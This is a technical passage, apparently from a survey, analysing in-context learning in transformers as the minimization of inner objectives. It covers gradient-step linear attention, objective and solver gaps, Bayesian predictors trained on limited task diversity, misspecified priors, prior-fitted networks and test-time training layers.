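Now let the coordinates of $x_1$ be normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Their fourth moment is $3\sigma^4$ and their sixth is $15\sigma^6$, so for long training sequences

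$$c\to\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6}=\frac1{5\sigma^2}.$$

For five dimensions and 100 tokens, the size of the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the full formula gives $0.19/\sigma^2$, which is already close.

To find the resulting predictions, write out coordinate $j$ and divide it by the true next value:

$$\frac{\hat y_j}{(Wx_t)_j}=\frac{c}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_j}\Big)^{t-i}x_{1k}^2.$$

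The terms with $k=j$ add up to $c\,x_{1j}^2$. The others rotate and average to zero over the random choice of $W$, so the ratio has mean $c\,\sigma^2$, which tends to one fifth. Zheng and colleagues obtained this result, and longer test sequences do not change it.

It sounds worse than it is, because the ratio varies with the size of the coordinate. In a long sequence, a coordinate that starts at $\sigma$ gets a prediction of 0.2 times the truth, one that starts at $2\sigma$ gets 0.8 times, and one that starts at $3\sigma$ gets 1.8 times. The large coordinates matter most for the squared error, which is

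$$\mathbb E\big[(c\,x^3-x)^2\big]=15c^2\sigma^6-6c\,\sigma^4+\sigma^2=0.4\,\sigma^2.$$

The layer's error is thus 60% lower than that of always predicting zero. A step five times as large would make the average ratio 1, but the error would be ten times that of predicting zero. Training found the best available step, but no fixed step suits every sequence.

Exact least squares would remove the error entirely. Arrange the inputs as columns of a matrix $X=(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. Because each coordinate is multiplied by the same $\lambda_j$ at every step,

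$$X=\operatorname{diag}(x_1)\begin{pmatrix}1&\lambda_1&\cdots&\lambda_1^{t-2}\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\ 1&\lambda_d&\cdots&\lambda_d^{t-2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second factor is a Vandermonde matrix, which has rank $d$ when the $\lambda_j$ are distinct and there are at least $d$ columns. If no coordinate of $x_1$ is zero, $X$ then has full rank, and only the true $W$ has zero loss. With random $\lambda_j$ and a normally distributed $x_1$, the $\lambda_j$ are distinct and the coordinates of $x_1$ are nonzero with probability 1. (If two of the $\lambda_j$ coincide, the data do not determine $W$, but the smallest-norm solution still predicts the next token correctly once the context is long enough, because the sequence stays in the subspace it has already covered.) In long sequences, the objective gap is therefore zero, and the whole error of $0.4\sigma^2$ per coordinate is a solver gap.

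The regression-trained layer of the last section also took one step, but it made little error on long prompts because the input covariance was nearly the same in each of them. Here, the inputs of a sequence all come from a single starting point, and their covariance approaches a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries $x_{1j}^2$, which differs from sequence to sequence.

Changing the scale makes the gap much more harmful. If every start doubles in size, the squared error rises to 5.8 times that of predicting zero, because large coordinates now overshoot badly. The average ratio still looks better, rising from 0.2 to 0.8. Exact least squares would predict perfectly at either scale.

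### Other starting vectors

For the single step to recover the next token, Zheng and colleagues show that a stronger condition is both necessary and sufficient under their moment condition. In long sequences, for every start and every $W$,

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2}\,\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^*\;x_t\;\to\;x_t,$$

where $x_i^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $x_i$. When the $\lambda_j$ are distinct, this amounts to requiring that all nonzero coordinates have the same size, $\sqrt{\kappa_2/\kappa_1}$.

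The example is a sparse start, in which one randomly chosen coordinate is $+a$ or $-a$ and the rest are zero. The learned step is $c=1/a^2$, which makes the prediction exactly right as long as $a$ stays the same. If $a$ doubles after training, the prediction is four times too large, as happened to the regression-trained layer when its inputs doubled.

Starting every sequence at the all-ones vector violates the moment condition, because the vector's coordinates do not have mean zero. Training then finds a plain gradient step only if the experimenter holds the off-diagonal weights fixed, since the gradient with respect to those weights is not zero at the plain-step solution. In simulations, the weights settled into dense matrices with strong diagonals, which resembles preconditioned gradient descent. With all coordinates of size 1, plain gradient descent would still predict almost every sequence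 correctly in the limit of long sequences, but training departs from it because other weights do better at finite lengths. The learned algorithm therefore depends on details of the data that have little to do with whether the simpler algorithm would work.

### False pairs: when the inner objective is wrong

von Oswald and colleagues also gave their trained softmax transformers a task from outside the training distribution. The prompt is a list of regression examples,

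$$x_1,\;y_1,\;x_2,\;y_2,\;\dots,\;x_n,\;y_n,$$

followed by a new input. The inputs are independent normal vectors, and $y_i=Wx_i$ for a random orthogonal $W$. The networks had never trained on such prompts, but their error fell as they received more examples. The ability to learn from examples thus emerged from next-token prediction alone.

They remained worse than ordinary regression because the early layers bind every neighbouring pair of tokens. This is correct for a dynamical system, where each observation produces the next. In the new prompt, $x_i$ produces $y_i$, but $y_i$ is unrelated to $x_{i+1}$. The $n$ examples therefore yield $n$ true pairs and $n-1$ false ones, and the new input adds another false pair.

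With many examples we can calculate what exact least squares does to such a data set. The inputs and outputs have covariance $I$, and the false targets are independent of their inputs. Up to a constant, the average loss of a true pair and a false pair together is

$$\tfrac12\|W-\Phi\|_F^2+\tfrac12\|\Phi\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The false pairs act as a penalty on $\Phi$ that grows in step with the number of examples. The minimizer is $\Phi=W/2$, so the predictions are half the size they should be, and the squared error stays at a quarter of the error of predicting zero. This is an objective gap. More layers or a better solver would only bring the network closer to $W/2$.

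With few examples, the false pairs can make the error rise before it falls. von Oswald and colleagues observed such an early rise in their transformers and in ordinary least squares fitted to the same mixture of true and false pairs. Researchers have reported the same pattern, called early ascent, in large language models. The smallest case already has it. After one example in $d$ dimensions, the smallest-norm fit satisfies $\Phi x_1=y_1$ and also $\Phi y_1=x_q$, where $x_q$ is the new input. Averaging over random vectors and matrices gives an error, relative to predicting zero, of

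$$1-\frac2d+\frac2{d-3}.$$

This value is above 1 in every dimension for which it is finite. Fitting the true pair helps a little, but fitting the false one does more harm. The value keeps rising until the number of pairs approaches the number of dimensions, where an unpenalized fit is most sensitive to false targets, and then falls towards one quarter.

A separator between examples reduces the problem. The separator was one extra token, tuned by gradient descent on the regression task while the network's own weights stayed fixed. Inserting it after each $y_i$ improved the predictions considerably. Adding a tuned 20-token prefix helped further, mainly with the first few examples. The least-squares calculation explains part of the effect. If the separator is a vector of zeros, the pair $(y_i,x_{i+1})$ is replaced by $(y_i,0)$, whose target is zero instead of a random vector, and $(0,x_{i+1})$,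 which has no influence on $\Phi$. The table gives the error of exact least squares in ten dimensions, again relative to predicting zero.

| Pairs in the fit | After one example | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs only | 0.90 | 0 |
| All neighbouring pairs | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| All neighbouring pairs, with a zero separator | 0.91 | 0.25 |

In this unpenalized fit, the separator only delays the rise in error. The error falls to 0.88 after two examples but climbs to 1.0 after three and 2.2 after four, as the number of pairs that affect the fit approaches the number of dimensions. With unlimited examples, the pairs $(y_i,0)$ still shrink the fit to $W/2$. Other separators would not bring the error of plain least squares below 0.25 either. If a tuned token lowers a transformer's error below 0.25, it must also change how the network binds its tokens or how much weight the pairs receive.

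A prompt with two consecutive regression tasks produces a similar gap. The transformers could learn the second task after the first, although their training included nothing similar. But $L_t$ weights old and new pairs equally. In the large-sample calculation, exact least squares starts the second task with an error of 1.25, worse than predicting zero, because it still uses the first matrix, scaled by one half. Once the context has as many examples of the second task as of the first, the error is 0.63. It approaches 0.25 only as examples of the second task come to dominate the context.

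### Does a gradient step amount to an objective?

A critic can accept all these formulas and still deny that the network has an objective, because it doesn't run the explicit search that Hubinger and colleagues require. One layer of linear attention only adds up products of stored vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues note that others describe the same computation as a Hebbian memory, which strengthens the association between things that occur together.

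The single-step case makes the objection precise. Consider the objective

$$C(\Phi)=-\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}^\top\Phi\,s_{t'},$$

which rewards correlation between predictions and outcomes and has no minimum. Its gradient equals that of $L_t$ at $\Phi=0$, so one step from zero gives the same prediction under either objective. Adding a penalty $\|\Phi\|_F^2/(2\eta)$ to $C$ gives an objective whose exact minimizer is

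$$\Phi=\eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top,$$

which is again the same prediction. Under the least-squares description, the one-fifth result is a solver gap. Under this other description the solver is perfect, and the same error is an objective gap. The total excess loss is a fact about the network, but its division into two gaps depends on the objective we attribute to it.

The best reply to the objection is that the descriptions make different predictions about other networks and data. Under $C$ with the penalty, the minimizer is already reached, so there is no reason to expect extra layers to help. Under least squares, extra layers should bring the predictions closer to the exact solution, and von Oswald and colleagues found that they did. A first layer that starts from a nonzero $\Phi_0$ also subtracts the initial model's errors, which the gradient of $L_t$ requires and the gradient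 of $C$ does not. The least-squares account also explains why regression prompts cause an early rise in error, and a control without a neural network reproduced the effect. A description that predicts failures outside the training distribution has more support than one that only matches the loss on data from that distribution.

Even so, the least-squares account supports only the looser notion of an inner objective introduced at the start, and the fit to squared error is imperfect. Von Oswald and colleagues report faint additional structure in the weights of a trained single layer, which they attribute to a slightly modified inner objective. The account is a useful approximation on the data where researchers have tested it, but larger regression-trained transformers have failed under distribution shift, which is a reason not to extend it much further.

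### Dependent data with more than one objective

In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a case where squared error describes only part of the computation. Each example in their prompts is a short sequence of zeros and ones from a Markov chain, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next. All the sequences in a prompt share the same transition probabilities, and the model must predict the final state of a new sequence.

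For sequences with two possible states, 0 and 1, they derive the weights that minimize the outer loss of a single linear attention layer. Many of the best weights are zero in regression with independent, mean-zero inputs. Here those weights are nonzero because the states do not have mean zero and successive states depend on one another. The best layer therefore does more than the simple gradient step of the regression case.

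Longer sequences are harder to analyse, so Ding and colleagues replace the products of weights in the layer's formula with free parameters, which makes the problem convex and gives it a unique solution. But recovering actual weights from that solution is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For some chains no such weights exist, so one layer may be unable to reach the solution. The hardness result concerns exact recovery in the worst case, so training may still find good weights in practice. In the paper's experiments, single layers did poorly, and adding a second and a third layer improved accuracy substantially.

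For linear attention layers with a particular weight structure, they prove that a pass through the network is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent on several objectives at once. One is the squared error on the examples. Others are linear in the parameters, so they have no minimum, and some contain cubic terms. In a trained ten-layer network, the objectives moved towards a good compromise over the first layers, but beyond a certain depth all of them got worse. Each layer still follows gradients, but it is hard to say that the network as a whole minimizes any single objective. The objective gap is undefined until someone picks an objective that has a minimizer.

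### How much carries over to language models

The direct evidence for least squares comes from small networks trained on continuous synthetic data. von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences lack the deep hierarchical structure of language, and they call for more work outside this controlled setting. They note that large language models, like these small networks, show early ascent and improve with tuned prompts and prefixes. These parallels are suggestive, but false pairs are only one possible cause of early ascent, and a tuned prompt could help a model that runs a very different algorithm.

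Token binding has firmer support. It coincides with the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in language models. They found that its appearance during training strongly correlates with improvements in in-context learning. The second half of the circuit, however, differs from least squares. It looks for earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them:

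$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}\,\operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\big(\beta\,s_{t'}^\top s_t\big).$$

A large $\beta$ makes this almost a lookup of the single best match. von Oswald and colleagues argue against this account for their own networks. Lookup needs a strongly nonlinear softmax, but in high dimensions the loss hardly changed when they replaced a softmax layer after the first with a linear layer trained to imitate it. Lookup also gets worse as the dimension grows, because close matches become rare, while least squares hardly gets worse if the context grows in proportion. In text, though, the same word or phrase often recurs exactly, so lookup may work well there. The linear fit is therefore much less established for language models than the binding that precedes it.

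The inner fit also depends on variety in the training data. When von Oswald and colleagues gave every training sequence the same matrix $W$, they found no evidence of the proposed algorithms in the weights and very little in the probes. Even a single layer predicted far better than a gradient step on the context could, because it had stored the matrix in its weights. Text mixes rules that hold everywhere with rules that change from one document to the next, so a language model can benefit from storing the first kind in its weights and inferring the second kind from context.

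## Transformers trained on too few tasks

Much training data falls between data where every sequence follows the same rule and data where each sequence follows a new one, because it contains many tasks but only a limited number. On such data, the predictor with the lowest training loss works out which training task its examples come from, and it cannot learn any other task. Transformers trained on enough tasks instead learn a predictor that has a higher training loss but also solves new tasks.

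### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Suppose that training draws a task $w$ from a distribution $\pi$, then a context $C$ (some examples and a query), and finally the answer $y$. Let $m(C)$ be the average answer over all training sequences with context $C$. For any predictor $f$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f(C))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(y-m(C))^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(m(C)-f(C))^2\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because $y-m(C)$ averages to zero in every context. Only the last term depends on $f$, so the outer loss is lowest at $f=m$.

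To compute $m(C)$, we average the answers that the tasks would give, weighting each task by its probability given the examples. Bayes' rule makes this weight proportional to $\pi(w)$ times the probability of the examples under $w$. The best predictor is therefore a Bayesian one whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. For $M$ equally common linear tasks $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it predicts with the weights

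$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-S(w_i)/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-S(w_i)/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S(w)=\sum_j (y_j-w^\top x_j)^2.$$

Nagler (2023) proves in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that the best predicted probabilities under cross-entropy are the same kind of weighted average. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that language models learn in context by this sort of inference.

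We can write the Bayesian answer as the minimizer of an inner objective. Among all distributions $q$ over tasks, the posterior (the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the examples) minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\Big[\frac{S(w)}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+D(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term measures how badly the tasks fit the examples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which is infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a task that $\pi$ excludes. The inner objective thus includes the assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If that distribution is standard normal, the posterior mean is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, which can recover any linear task given enough examples. If there are only $M$ training tasks, the prior excludes every other task, and the divergence for those tasks stays infinite no matter how many examples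 are provided.

### Two known slopes and a third

Let the training tasks be lines through the origin with slope $-1$ or $+1$, equally often. The inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise is normal with variance 1. Each example changes the log-odds in favour of $+1$ by

$$\tfrac12\big[(y+x)^2-(y-x)^2\big]=2xy.$$

When this predictor is given a task with slope 0.3, the log-odds of $+1$ over $-1$ rise by an average of $2\times0.3=0.6$ per example. After ten examples they average 6, which is odds of about 400 to 1, but they vary widely between prompts, and in about one prompt in six the odds still favour $-1$. With more examples, the odds favour $+1$ in nearly all prompts, and the squared error in the slope tends to $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$. The table compares this predictor with ridge regression with a penalty of 1.

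| Examples | Error of the two-slope predictor | Error of ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| no limit | 0.49 | 0 |

The examples make the two-slope predictor worse. With no examples, it averages its two slopes to zero, which is closer to the true slope of 0.3 than either $+1$ or $-1$. A mixture of 65% on $+1$ and 35% on $-1$ would give exactly 0.3. But the posterior doesn't stay mixed as examples accumulate, because under the predictor's prior they must all come from the same slope.

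The ranking is reversed on the training tasks. After ten examples from a line of slope $+1$ or $-1$, the average error is about 0.002 for the two-slope predictor and 0.09 for ridge regression. An outer loss that includes only those two slopes is therefore lower for the two-slope predictor, even though that predictor cannot learn a third slope.

### Where belief settles

The 0.6 is also the difference between two divergences. In this example, the divergence of slope $w$ from the truth is $(w-0.3)^2/2$, which is 0.245 for $+1$ and 0.845 for $-1$. In general, belief tends to concentrate on the available hypothesis with the smallest divergence, which earlier sections called the best approximation. Robert Berk described this behaviour in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved it for much larger classes, mainly on the conditions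 that the prior puts enough probability close to the nearest hypothesis and that the class is not too complex.

Misspecification can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal noise can still recover the true regression curve. But such results can require more than the usual condition on the prior's support, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

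Even when a posterior concentrates around the right value, its spread can be wrong. If a regular model contains the true distribution, its posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance matches the actual variance of the estimate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that this match fails when the model is misspecified. For example, if we estimate a mean from $n$ observations and assume the noise has variance 1 when it is really 4, the posterior variance is about $1/n$, but the estimate's variance is $4/n$. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions of the theorem for well-specified and misspecified models that replace the usual smoothness assumptions with convexity.

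*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple regression problem in which the posterior does not settle on the nearest hypothesis. Each data point depends on a coin toss. Heads gives an input between $-1$ and 1 and an output of pure noise around zero, and tails gives the point $(0,0)$. The models are polynomials up to degree 50 that assume the same noise variance at every input. They include the flat line at zero, which is both the nearest hypothesis and the best for squared error. With 100 points, the Bayesian average still overfits badly, and as the data grow, the posterior moves to increasingly complex models.

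The noiseless points at zero cause the problem. A mixture of many curves can make predictions with less uncertainty at some inputs than at others, which no single model in the class can do. The mixture therefore assigns the data a higher probability than the nearest hypothesis does, even though its average curve has a larger squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, chosen from the data; in this example, $\eta$ came out near 0.4. They leave open how often real data behave this way. Their method would not fix the two-slope predictor, because any fixed $\eta$ only slows the growth of its log-odds to $0.6\eta$ per example.

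### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained transformers follow the finite-task Bayesian answer. They drew $M$ weight vectors of 8 numbers each from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these vectors and 16 fresh examples with noise of variance 0.25. The main model was an 8-layer transformer trained on 500,000 batches of 256 sequences. They compared it with two exact methods. The finite-task predictor given above is the best possible on the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

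With up to about $2^6=64$ tasks, the transformer matched the finite-task predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved away from that predictor's and towards those of ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task, without adding tasks, made the predictions less like ridge regression just below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000), but more like it above the threshold. With $2^{15}$ tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

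Even $2^{15}$ (about 33,000) training tasks cover the space too sparsely for the two exact methods to agree. By a rough calculation, a new task lies at a squared distance of about 0.9 from the nearest training task, so the finite-task predictor would keep an error of about that size however many examples it had. Ridge regression's error falls below 0.3 after 16 examples.

The finite-task predictor still has a lower loss on the training tasks. Sixteen examples carry about 22 bits of information about the task on average, and 15 bits are enough to pick one task out of $2^{15}$. A network that used its stored list of tasks could therefore usually identify the task and predict with almost no error beyond the noise. A network that ignores the list has a higher training loss, and by the identity at the start of this section, the difference is the average squared distance between its predictions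 and those of the finite-task predictor. On new tasks from the normal distribution, the same identity holds with ridge regression as the best predictor, so moving towards ridge regression reduces the loss there. If we take ridge regression as the inner objective, its objective gap is positive on the training tasks and zero on the new ones.

The outer loss doesn't reward success on new tasks, so the explanation must lie in how training proceeds. Raventós and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. The first is that the models needed more training. To test this, they trained smaller models, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for up to 2 million steps. Below the threshold, the predictions approached ridge regression early on and then moved away again. Above it, they kept approaching ridge regression, much as they did in a model trained on unlimited tasks, though they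 might still reverse with even longer training. The second explanation is that the network stores its tasks only imprecisely. To test this, they changed the finite-task predictor's prior to use a normal distribution around each task, with the best possible width. The transformer still beat this predictor on new tasks.

The threshold number of tasks rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number needed to fill the space grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Making the smaller models wider or deeper raised the threshold, so a larger network may need more varied training before it generalizes.

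### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies two-layer transformers that can likewise either memorize their training tasks or generalize, but the tasks are $K$ fixed tables of transition probabilities instead of regression tasks. The paper reports separate circuits for the two solutions. The memorizing circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes into one vector that identifies the table, and combines this vector with the current state to recall stored probabilities. Copying the vector from a sequence generated by one table into a sequence generated by another made the network predict according to the first table. The generalizing circuit is an induction head, as described in the last section, and needs no stored table.

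The network learned only to memorize when trained on fewer than about 94 tables. Above that number, the induction head formed first. The paper attributes this boundary to competition between the two circuits, in which the one that predicts better early on receives more of the gradient and suppresses the other. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, with the same architecture and data. Labeling each table for the network, which speeds up memorizing, raised the boundary tenfold.

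Networks trained on between 94 and about 7,000 tables generalized only temporarily. With enough further training, they memorized their tables, so the training loss fell while predictions for new tables got worse. The delay before this happened grew so steeply with $K$ that the researchers extrapolate it to infinity near 7,000 tables, where they suspect the network runs out of room to store them. Limited storage may not explain the regression results as well, because a blurred memory of the tasks did not reproduce those results.

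Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, reach a similar picture by comparing error rates. If the network has met an input $N$ times and there are $c$ possible labels, the best memorized prediction has an excess cross-entropy of about

$$\frac{c-1}{2}\,\frac{\log N}{N}.$$

For ten labels this is 0.21 after 100 encounters and 0.03 after 1,000. In their model, the error of a predictor that copies labels from the context depends on how many of those labels are irrelevant, and further training does not remove it. Copying from the context therefore works better for rare inputs at first, but memory can become more accurate later. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain facts, and its ability to learn from context declined.

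### Training on part of the task space

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each of their tasks is a weight vector of length 1 in ten dimensions. They trained 12 transformers, each only on vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, with $\phi$ ranging from 15° to 180° across the models, and tested each on the entire sphere.

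With many noisy examples, the exact Bayesian answer converges to the nearest task in the permitted region. For $\phi=120°$ and a task directly opposite the fixed direction, the nearest permitted task is 60° away, which gives a squared error of $2-2\cos60°=1$, the same as always predicting zero. The transformers did much better. Those trained with $\phi$ below about 120° worked well only inside their region, but those trained with larger $\phi$ were about equally accurate everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

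The excluded region is small in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%, yet the change still came near 120°, so coverage alone does not explain it. Part of the explanation is that once $\phi$ exceeds 90°, every excluded task is the negative of a permitted one. A method whose predictions change sign when the example outputs do, such as least squares, can then handle both. The orthogonal subspaces on which Hill and colleagues' transformers failed have no such counterpart in the training data, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that this lack of similarity explains the different result.

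The number of tasks and their spread matter separately. Goddard and colleagues varied both in a further 480 models. Models trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region could learn new tasks only in that region, and only those trained on many tasks from a wide region could learn tasks from the whole sphere. The narrowly trained models did, however, beat least squares within their region when given few examples.

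A transformer that generalizes to all linear tasks still has a misspecified prior when the new task is not linear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained each transformer on one of three kinds of function (linear functions, functions linear in the squared inputs, or small neural networks) and tested it on the other two. Given enough examples, its error approached that of a model from the training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The transformers behaved as if they had found the best approximation within their training class, and more variety within that class did not help.

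The same researchers gave Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 language model, words that a random linear rule had assigned to ten labels. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. A small transformer trained on such problems solved the task, so the examples contained enough information to solve it.

### When more examples correct a wrong prior

Ridge regression also starts with a wrong belief in the example with slope 0.3, since it expects slopes around zero. But its prior gives some density to every slope, and the resulting bias of $0.3/(n+1)$ disappears as the number of examples $n$ grows. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general version for the exact Bayesian predictor. After $T$ observations, the average divergence between the inferred task and the true task $w^*$ is at most

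$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(w^*)\big)}{T},$$

plus a term of order $(\log T)/T$ that hardly depends on the prior. Here $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that selects the divergence. An unlikely task therefore takes longer to learn, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its improbability. If the prior density at $w^*$ is zero, the error need not vanish.

The logarithm makes the tails of the training distribution important. For a slope of 10, when the training slopes have variance 1, $\log(1/\pi)$ is about 51 under a normal distribution and about 9.7 under a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall off much more slowly. The bound therefore requires about a fifth as many examples with the heavy-tailed prior.

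Azizian and Hasan also show that heavy tails make some training tasks extreme, so training needs more tasks before a low training loss carries over to new ones. They trained transformers on linear regression with weights drawn from normal and Student's $t$ distributions of equal variance. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution worked best for test tasks near the centre, and the heavy-tailed distributions worked best for those far away. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Long-range dependence between observations also increased the number of tasks needed. In one experiment on random processes, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence was strong but barely changed it when the dependence was weak.

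A trained transformer only approximates the Bayesian predictor. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, take this into account. They measure the shift from the training tasks $\pi$ to the test tasks $\mu$ by

$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu(w)}{\pi(w)}\Big)^2\Big]-1.$$

If the true functions stay between $-R$ and $R$ and the network's predictions are clipped to that range, the squared error on test tasks, leaving out the noise, is at most

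$$4R\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\mu,\pi)\big)\,\mathcal E}+2B_\mu.$$

$\mathcal E$ is the amount by which the transformer's outer loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's on the training distribution, and $B_\mu$ is the Bayesian predictor's own error on the test tasks. The shift multiplies only $\mathcal E$, which a large enough network with enough training data can make arbitrarily small. For a mixture of smooth and rough functions, Ma and colleagues prove that $B_\mu$ falls at the best possible rate for each degree of smoothness, even though the network isn't given the function's smoothness.

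The two-slope example shows the limit of this guarantee. If every test task has slope $+1$, then $\chi^2=1$ and the first term grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the test slope is 0.3, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The theorem therefore covers tasks that are rare in training, but not tasks that are absent from it. It also requires the transformer to be close to the Bayesian predictor, whereas the transformers Goddard and colleagues studied could solve excluded tasks only because they deviated from that predictor.

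### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Some developers design networks based on this theory. They train a transformer, called a prior-data fitted network, on synthetic data sets drawn from a prior of their choice, so that it imitates Bayesian prediction in a single pass. Müller and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and TabPFN, a network for small tables of data, made it widely known. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes how developers train the network only once for each prior and then use it on new data sets.

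The choice of prior becomes the main assumption. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a prior with the broadest possible coverage. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that the synthetic data also imply a prior for the causal effect the user wants to estimate. If this prior differs from the truth, it can bias the estimate as an overlooked common cause would.

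Nagler proves that, under suitable conditions, exact Bayesian prediction converges to the nearest hypothesis in the prior, even if the prior excludes the truth. But a network has learned to imitate Bayesian prediction only on data sets of the sizes it trained on, which for TabPFN were 1 to 1,023 examples. On larger data sets, there is no reason to expect it to follow Bayes' rule for any prior. TabPFN still improved when given more data, and Nagler explains this by splitting its error into variance, the part that changes from one sample to another, and bias, the part that remains on average.

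In a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights, the variance falls as the context grows, whatever the weights are, because attention gives each example less influence. The bias is harder to remove. To predict correctly for a rich enough set of functions, a network must eventually rely only on examples close to the query, but softmax attention always gives distant examples some influence. Nagler tested TabPFN on 500 simulated data sets with five inputs. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples. So a longer context may fail to correct the predictions even if the prior contains the truth.

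Nagler's remedy gives the unchanged network only the examples nearest to each query. The unknown function is almost flat over a small neighbourhood, which makes it easier to approximate. With this change, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 examples, but the variance was slightly larger.

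## Layers that are given an inner objective by design

Researchers have so far had to infer a network's inner objective from its weights or errors. Some recent networks instead have an inner objective built into each layer, so anyone can measure it while the model runs, minimize it further or replace it. The results look contradictory. Minimizing the inner objective more thoroughly improves predictions in one such network but worsens them in others, and networks retrained to increase the inner loss do about as well as before.

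### How a test-time training layer works

A test-time training layer updates some of its own weights on the input. In the most common design, it multiplies each token's hidden vector $x_t$ by three matrices to get a key $k_t=\theta_Kx_t$, a value $v_t=\theta_Vx_t$ and a query $q_t=\theta_Qx_t$. These matrices are ordinary weights and stay fixed after training. The layer also contains a small network $f_W$, whose "fast weights" $W$ start from a learned setting and change as the layer reads the text:

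$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}),\qquad \ell_t(W)=\tfrac12\|f_W(k_t)-v_t\|^2.$$

The layer's output is $f_{W_t}(q_t)$. On the usual interpretation, the fast weights are a memory that stores key-value pairs, and the layer uses the query to retrieve a value from it. The memory has a fixed size, so the computation per token stays constant, whereas ordinary attention compares each new token with all earlier ones.

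The designer chooses only the form of the inner objective. Outer training differentiates through the updates to set the three matrices, so it determines what the keys and values contain. The values need not correspond to anything in the text, such as the next word.

Many layers use the dot-product loss $-\langle v_t,f_W(k_t)\rangle$ instead of squared error. If $f_W(k)=Wk$, the two updates are

$$\text{squared error: }\;W\leftarrow W+\eta\,(v-Wk)k^\top,\qquad \text{dot product: }\;W\leftarrow W+\eta\,vk^\top.$$

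*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) examines what happens when a key returns with a new value. Suppose a key of length 1 first has the value $a$ and later $b$, the memory starts empty, and $\eta=1$. The squared-error update subtracts the old prediction, so the memory returns $b$. With the dot-product update, it returns $a+b$. The dot-product loss has no minimum here, like the correlation objective in the section on sequence prediction.

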